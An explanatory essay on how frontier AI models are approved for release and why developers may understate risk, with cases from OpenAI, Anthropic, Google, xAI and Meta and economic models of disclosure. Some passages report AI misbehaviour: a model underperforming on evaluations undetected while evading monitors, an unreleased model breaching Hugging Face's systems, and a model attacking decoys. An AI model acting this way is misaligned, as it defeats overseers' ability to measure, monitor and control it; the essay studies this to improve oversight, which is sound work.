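# Deployment approval and the incentive to understate AI model risk

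## How AI models are approved for release

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff test what the model can do. They look especially for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. They add safeguards and write up the remaining risk, and then someone decides whether to release the model. A gate is a rule that forbids releasing a model, or using it inside the company, until someone approves. At the leading developers, the people who give this approval are mostly the company's own executives, advised by its employees. Governments have begun to require documentation of the process, but as of December 2026 no general law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to wait for an official's approval.

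The reviewer is whoever approves or checks the risk estimate, which may be an internal board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Reviewers rely largely on information from the developer, which has an incentive to understate the risk because a high estimate can delay or stop a release, while a low one lets it go ahead. Understatement means reporting a lower risk than the developer's evidence supports, or than the evidence would support if the developer had looked properly. A developer that skips a test that would have revealed a serious risk has not lied, but it leaves the reviewer as badly informed as if it had.

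### One model, from first tests to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published enough along the way for an outsider to follow the main steps.

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each area it sets two capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or the law requires stronger safeguards. The lower threshold, High, covers abilities that significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release. The upper threshold,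 Critical, covers abilities that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and a model at that level needs safeguards even during development.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Slower tests can follow, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour or outside evaluators run studies in a biology laboratory. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its staff worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In further tests led by experts, it broke out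 of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

The next step, comparing the results with the threshold, requires judgment. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". It treats scores as one input to a decision based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On September 1, it said that Astra had become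 its first model to reach that level.

The choice of safeguards depends on how harm could occur. A malicious user might direct the model, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, while Sol refused 59%. The company also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. To prevent unauthorised actions, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It also ran a decoy test after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. These precautions took time, and OpenAI paused some of Astra's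 training for two weeks after the breach and delayed parts of its development and release.

Decision-makers receive the findings in two internal documents. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days after announcing this conclusion and 27 days after the first public warning.

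### System cards, safety cases and risk reports

Outsiders normally see a system card rather than those internal reports. A developer publishes this document with a model to describe the tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks, the treatment of users under 18 and the controls on Astra's use inside the company. Developers can revise a system card after releasing the model. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had added caveats about what its tests of the model's behaviour could establish, and had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation.

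*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one, and the evidence is test results. Under this approach, the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but also gives it a reason to select favourable evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance,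 and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, even though nuclear power and aviation have long used them.

AI developers do not yet meet that standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and noted that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

A risk report describes the current level of risk without having to show that a standard is met. It can be excellent even if it finds that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety case with that finding has failed. The term comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote in February and last revised in July. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, the company states how much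 risk remains after its safeguards and whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

Unlike system cards, risk reports do not come out with every release. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

### Who decides at each company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. On capabilities, the group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. On safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and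 may reject the group's advice, while a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees these decisions. The group has also committed to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which shows some awareness of the drawbacks of delay.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

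At Anthropic, the company's own experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on release or further development. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board.

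One important exception concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. A developer that relies on marginal risk can concede that its model is dangerous and still argue for release on the ground that the danger exists anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve the report explicitly. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

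Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a corporate governance body judged a safety case adequate. Google gave three councils as examples, two within Google DeepMind and one in the wider company, but did not specify which of them makes the final decision.

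### Disclosure, internal approval and government approval

Release rules come in three strengths. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish information, even if it is unfavorable. An internal approval rule requires the developer to get approval from a particular person or body within the company. A government approval rule requires an agency's consent before release, as most countries require for new medicines.

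California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is mainly a disclosure law. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers can face civil penalties for violations, but neither law requires them to get state approval before releasing a model.

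The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places more requirements on the company's own decision. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act on which the code is based is binding. A signatory must assess the risks of its most advanced models, decide whether they are acceptable, and send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The office can ask questions and take action, but the developer does not need its permission to release a model.

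OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian law and the European code. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. At least every six months, it considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These steps are sensible, but OpenAI itself makes the judgment at each one. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for a disaster than OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident rather than thousands of casualties.

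The laws resemble the companies' own practices because lawmakers largely took those practices and made parts of them compulsory. The companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would go beyond that. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to how medicines are regulated, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would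 place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

### What the developer knows and the reviewer does not

A regulator with the power to block a model would still have to base its decision on evidence that comes mostly from the developer.

At OpenAI, staff compile the automated test results for the Safety Advisory Group together with "any noteworthy observations", so someone has decided what is noteworthy before the group sees the results. The group can ask for more research or an independent opinion, but a reviewer who does not know the model well may not know which further test to ask for. Outside evaluators test the model itself if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

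The effort that goes into testing is even harder to see from outside. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may give the model tools, let it try many times, or use a version that rarely refuses. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that the testers had missed much. To its credit, its internal report had disclosed the gaps, but a reader who had only the scores could not have found them. OpenAI rightly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

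Sometimes even the developer cannot be sure what its model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers deliberately pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI has mostly seen this when the model was instructed to do it, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, this result makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability, even when the developer tested diligently and reported everything.

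Some results never reach the reader. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports, aims to give a brief reason, and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. This helps with material removed from a draft. But if a team leaves out a test result from the start because it dislikes it, there is no redaction to disclose, and an outside reader has little way to discover that the test took place.

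## Ways of understating a risk

A developer understates a risk when it reports the risk as smaller than the evidence indicates, including evidence it would have had if it had looked properly. It can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, and even if the model turns out to be harmless, because it may have had no good grounds for saying so.

"Looked properly" needs a standard, because otherwise every missed danger would count as understatement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a sensible one, which is that the effort testers put into drawing out an ability should match the resources of the people who might misuse it. If the worry is a criminal group with several months and a large budget, an afternoon of prompting isn't a proper test. The standard is still loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, gave this part of OpenAI's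 policy 75% because the company listed testing techniques without saying what resources it assumed attackers would have.

A developer that tests to this standard, reports what it found and still gets the risk wrong has made an honest error. Such errors are common. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after releasing a system. Optimism is harder to distinguish from understatement. A team that believes in its product will tend to read an ambiguous result favourably, but if it publishes the result and its reasoning, a reviewer can disagree. If the team lets its confidence determine which tests it runs or which results it reports, its report understates the risk, even if the team is sincere. When a model underperforms on tests without the developer causing it to, the results mislead the developer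 too, so the developer understates the risk only if it has reason to suspect the underperformance and doesn't disclose it.

### Seven kinds of understatement

The most direct way to understate a risk is to make a false statement, either about the risk or about the approval process. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A lie like the one Murati alleged is risky for the person who tells it, because a colleague can ask the lawyers. The other ways of understating a risk do not require false statements.

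Selective reporting understates a risk by using only some of the true results. One way to do this is to choose a favourable measure. *FUSE* (2026), a method for testing dangerous abilities, separates what a model knows, how well it resists misuse and how harmful its answers are. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses will understate the risk, since a model can refuse most dangerous requests and still give usable answers to a few. Another way is to leave out a caveat. Anthropic once wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done so well on a set of biology questions that the test could no longer rule out danger. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) points out that Anthropic later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, but did not repeat the warning.

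A model can score too low if its testers have too little time, poor tools or an early version. Meta once argued that its tests ruled out dangerous cyber abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch concluded that the model was not dangerous but that Meta's reasoning was wrong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, that outside testers had only days to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

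A developer can also skip a test altogether. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how Google handled an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The update, released in February 2026, scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked about them, Google pointed to its evaluations of the older model, and later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. These trials are slow and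 expensive, so skipping one isn't automatically understatement, but it becomes so if the developer then reports low risk with a confidence that only the trial could have justified.

Sometimes a developer runs a test, gets a bad result and argues that the rule does not cover the model. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher reasonably objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only chats. One remedy is to base a rule's scope on facts that the developer cannot reinterpret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that its reporting rules should cover any paper that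 evaluates certain dangerous abilities, whatever the paper concludes. Researchers could still avoid the rules by not running the evaluation.

A developer may instead redefine a threshold as its model approaches it. In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Its policy, as written, called for safeguards at that level against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. Developers can have good reasons to revise thresholds, including better science, so when and how openly they do so matters. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, calls for developers to set minimum scores before seeing results,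 so that nobody can choose minimums to fit them. Even in the paper's own trial, nobody had set any, and the system would have fallen short of a uniform minimum of 0.80 on two counts.

Finally, a developer can report marginal risk in place of total risk. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger from the other four, and someone who read all five reports would not learn how large that danger is. Estimating marginal risk is legitimate, and OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for it in their policies, but presenting it as the total risk is an understatement. Anthropic avoided this in its February 2026 risk report by also considering the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of that report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in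 the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low too.

### How much testing effort changes the result

Much of the effort in a modern test is computing time, which evaluators measure in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. A token budget limits how long the model can work on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. They let each model summarise its work when it ran short of memory and submit new answers after a failed attempt. On five of the benchmarks, they could compare the results with those from a typical published budget.

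| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
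| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied so much between models that the margins around them were nearly as wide as the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. The higher figure is probably the better guide for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. It may be too high for biology, where a novice might not know that a step has failed.

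The cybersecurity results are the most worrying for a reviewer. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that large budget did not show their full abilities. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets than older ones. If a developer gives each new model the same test, its scores will therefore understate its models' abilities by a growing amount, even though the testing may look consistent.

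Extra spending on testing doesn't affect all scores equally, so a reviewer can't make up for a low testing budget by adding a standard correction to every score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared how spending affected results on two kinds of security work. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded more often as the testers spent more money and tokens, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

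Differences between testing teams can be just as large. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. The gap between the two teams' scores for that model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch, which collected these cases, admits that it picked them to make a point, so they don't show how wrong scores usually are. *Frontier Lag* (2026) rightly argues that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers drew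 that ability out.

### Do published reports support their conclusions?

If scores depend this heavily on method, a useful report has to describe the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for what outsiders need to know. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report described in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none specified what results would have changed its conclusion.

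These omissions can change what a reader believes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators used their recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published that recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for not following it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

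AI Lab Watch was harsher about reports from the same period, finding that they mostly failed to support the companies' claims of safety. Its main complaint was that companies published strong results and declared the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the reports, but it doesn't show that the models were dangerous.

Both studies concern models from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's expert panel credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documented testing, including tests on versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It still gave all three a C+ for risk assessment. Companies rarely expressed their thresholds in numbers, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review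 of their evaluations.

### Three hard cases

**A developer says that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability.** This is usually the cautious thing to say. OpenAI said it of GPT-6 Astra before deciding that the model was Critical. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because the model might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But the phrase is an understatement if testers have already watched the model do the dangerous thing. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified severe failure can be enough to contradict a claim of safety, even if nobody knows how often it would recur. The phrase is also too weak if the developer is uncertain only because it skipped an available test that would have settled the matter.

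A phrase that places a model just short of a risk threshold deserves more suspicion. In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, and did so well on the fourth that the test was becoming too easy. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the model fell short of the threshold, but it did not give them.

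**A developer stops testing once a result falls below the line.** Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss a reading of British military standards that lets testing stop once the developer has one compelling safety case. They consider this a misreading, because safety engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. The more immediate problem is that a developer may stop after a low score but not after a high one. If a model's ability lies exactly on the line, each run has an even chance of scoring below it. A team that repeats the test after every high score and stops at the first low one then has a seven in eight chance of getting a low score within three runs.

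Stopping early also makes a lack of successful attacks look more reassuring than it is. If a model produces no working attack in 100 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer understates the risk if the score was still rising when it stopped testing and its report doesn't mention this, but not if it chose its stopping rule beforehand, reported every run, and had evidence that more effort no longer raised the score.

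**A developer reports only the lower estimate when its staff disagree.** Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had largely run out of tests hard enough to show whether the model could automate AI research, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

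METR objected to the survey as well as to the summary. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was nearly zero had to give the same answer. Because Anthropic queried only the higher answers, the follow-up could lower the overall estimate but could hardly raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and Anthropic had disclosed their first answers in the model's system card. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that view on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without trouble.

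A report understates the risk if it leaves out a disagreement that would change how much a reviewer trusts the estimate, or if the developer asks only the pessimists to reconsider. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by also questioning a few of the optimists and publishing the answers from before and after the questioning. A report can still reach a conclusion that some dissenters reject.

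### What a reviewer can detect

A careful reader can catch several kinds of understatement from documents alone. They can find a redefined threshold by comparing a policy with its earlier versions, and a doubtful exclusion from a rule's scope by comparing the rule's wording with the developer's excuse. They can recognise a marginal-risk argument because it uses other companies' models as its baseline. A checklist such as STREAM can also help them spot a missing standard test or human comparison. But a full checklist is less informative than an empty one, because a test can be thoroughly documented and still be poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may treat complete documentation as evidence of good testing.

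A reviewer usually needs access to the model to detect weak testing. The problem with Meta's cyber tests, for example, came to light because other people reran them. The reviewer needs the version that the developer intends to release, a budget comparable to a serious attacker's, and enough time to test before the decision. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use, which is too late to inform a decision about whether to allow that use.

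Detecting false statements, withheld results and hidden disagreements requires access to internal records and staff, as does finding out why a developer skipped a test. METR learned about the unanswered survey question from its correspondence with Anthropic and couldn't have learned about it from the risk report. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' access and conflicts of interest, so readers often can't tell whether an outside evaluator had such access. Staff also have to feel free to talk. In October 2026, safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI said it was responding to a "breach of trust", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

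## Why a gate rewards understatement

The case for expecting understatement doesn't depend on AI developers being unusually dishonest. It rests on four premises, which could hold just as well for a drug company or a bridge builder:

1. The developer knows more about the model's dangers than the reviewer does.
2. The reviewer's decision depends on what the developer reports.
3. Refusal or delay costs the developer a lot.
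4. The penalty the developer can expect for understating is smaller than that cost.

A developer that cared only about money would understate its model's risk whenever all four premises held. Real companies care about other things too, and some of their staff joined because they worry about these dangers. So the premises imply a steady pressure to understate risk, but not that every report is dishonest. The strength of that pressure depends on how far each premise is true.

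### When understating pays

Suppose a developer's model is riskier than the reviewer would accept. Let V be the value of releasing it now, compared with the delay or refusal that would follow an honest report. Let q be the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers and punishes the understatement, and let F be the penalty. Compared with reporting honestly, understating gains the developer V but carries an expected penalty of qF, for a net expected gain of V − qF. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if the penalty exceeds V/q.

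If a delay would cost a developer $500 million and the probability of detecting understatement is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter this developer even if detection were certain. Raising the detection probability to 50% would lower the threshold to $1 billion.

The 5% is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the burden of proving a violation usually falls on the regulator, while the developer keeps its data, training methods and model weights private, often using trade-secret law. A regulator that can only query the model has to infer its behaviour from a limited number of tests. To punish understatement rather than honest error, the regulator must also show what the developer knew or should have found out.

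F includes fines, but also customers who leave, staff who resign and lawsuits from people the model harms. For a company whose reputation rests on safety, these other losses could easily outweigh any fine. But an honest report can also provoke lawsuits or scandal, and these add to V because understating avoids them. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a danger before it had a remedy. They thought that without legal protection, developers might have strong reasons to suppress such information.

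### Reports gather just below the line

A developer can also choose how far to understate. Suppose that risk runs from 0 to 100, that the reviewer refuses anything above 50, and that the penalty is $1 billion for each point of understatement. With a 5% chance of detection, each point costs the developer $50 million on average. Release is worth $500 million, so understating by up to ten points is worthwhile. Developers whose true risk lies between 50 and 60 will all report 50. Those above 60 will tell the truth because understating enough to pass would cost more than release is worth, and those below 50 have no need to lie. The reviewer will see a cluster of reports at exactly 50 and none between 50 and 60.

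Now suppose the reviewer makes the consequence of a high estimate harsher, so that avoiding it is worth $1 billion. Developers with a true risk of up to 70 will now report 50. A report of 50 used to mean that the risk was at most 60, but now the risk could be as high as 70. The report is less informative and more dangerous models get through, even though the limit and the penalty for lying are the same. A regulator that toughens its gate therefore needs to improve detection or raise penalties at the same time.

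Developers can also stay below a threshold by changing the model instead of the report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes other researchers' warning that such a rule gives developers a reason to get under the threshold without making their models less dangerous.

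Penalties for silence can backfire too, although the best-known example only partly carries over to AI. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye in which a seller who hides bad news about an asset may have to pay damages. In this model, higher damages lead to less disclosure. The usual explanation is that damages insure buyers, who will then pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. An AI regulator can avoid this problem by having fines paid to the state, since those insure nobody. Schantl and Wagenhofer later added harm to the seller's reputation and found that sellers with very bad news disclose it, while those with moderately bad news keep quiet. Likewise, in the example above, only the developers far over the line are honest.

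### When nobody can check the report

In those examples, lying carried a penalty, but there is none for lying in much of a risk report, because nobody could show the claims to be false. A developer that calls serious misuse "unlikely", for example, is giving an opinion. Economists call statements like this, which can't be checked and carry no penalty, "cheap talk".

If the developer wants approval whatever the risk, the reviewer can learn nothing from cheap talk about that risk. If the reviewer approved every model whose developer wrote "low risk", every developer would write it, including those with dangerous models. A reviewer who understood this would decide as if there were no report. *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) notes on cheap talk for students at MIT, gives a sender who always wants the same answer as a standard case in which cheap talk conveys no information.

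A disaster would hurt developers too, so their interests partly overlap with the reviewer's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens in such cases. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reviewer wants safeguards that match it, while the developer wants safeguards that would suit a risk 0.1 lower. Exact reports can't last, because a developer whose model has a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The reviewer would learn to add 0.1, and the developer would then report an even lower number.

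A developer can still credibly give a vague report of whether the risk is below or above 0.7. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants safeguards suited to a risk of 0.6. If it reports "below", the reviewer assumes the middle of that range and sets safeguards for 0.35. If it reports "above", the reviewer sets them for 0.85. Both are 0.25 away from what it wants, so it is indifferent between them, and developers at every other risk level do best by telling the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more precise the report can be. If the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the reviewer can learn nothing from any report, even a two-way one.

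Real risk reports contain some claims that others can check and some that they can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes fully verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. A test score that an outsider can reproduce is near the verifiable end, while an assurance that the testers tried hard is near the cheap-talk end. A reviewer who wants honest reports should therefore ask for claims that someone could prove wrong.

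### Does silence give a developer away?

It is hard to deny that the developer now knows more than the regulator, but that needn't be permanent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that regulators routinely enter drug factories and obtain companies' tax records. A more ambitious objection is that a developer able to prove its claims will reveal everything voluntarily.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true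 number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who discloses makes buyers think less of those who stay silent.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies the same idea to a regulated firm that tries to persuade a regulator by choosing which data to provide. The regulator's best response is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything the firm omits is very unfavourable. Among AI developers, the one with the safest model would publish its tests to stand out, then the next safest would do so, and so on down to the most dangerous. If this worked, a reviewer could get honest reports simply by being suspicious.

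Milgrom's result requires that the regulator can detect when the firm has withheld something, and Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. But a reviewer of AI models often doesn't know which tests a developer has run. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold even information that wouldn't help their competitors. One reason, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises it, is that outsiders can't distinguish a manager who is hiding information from one who doesn't have it.

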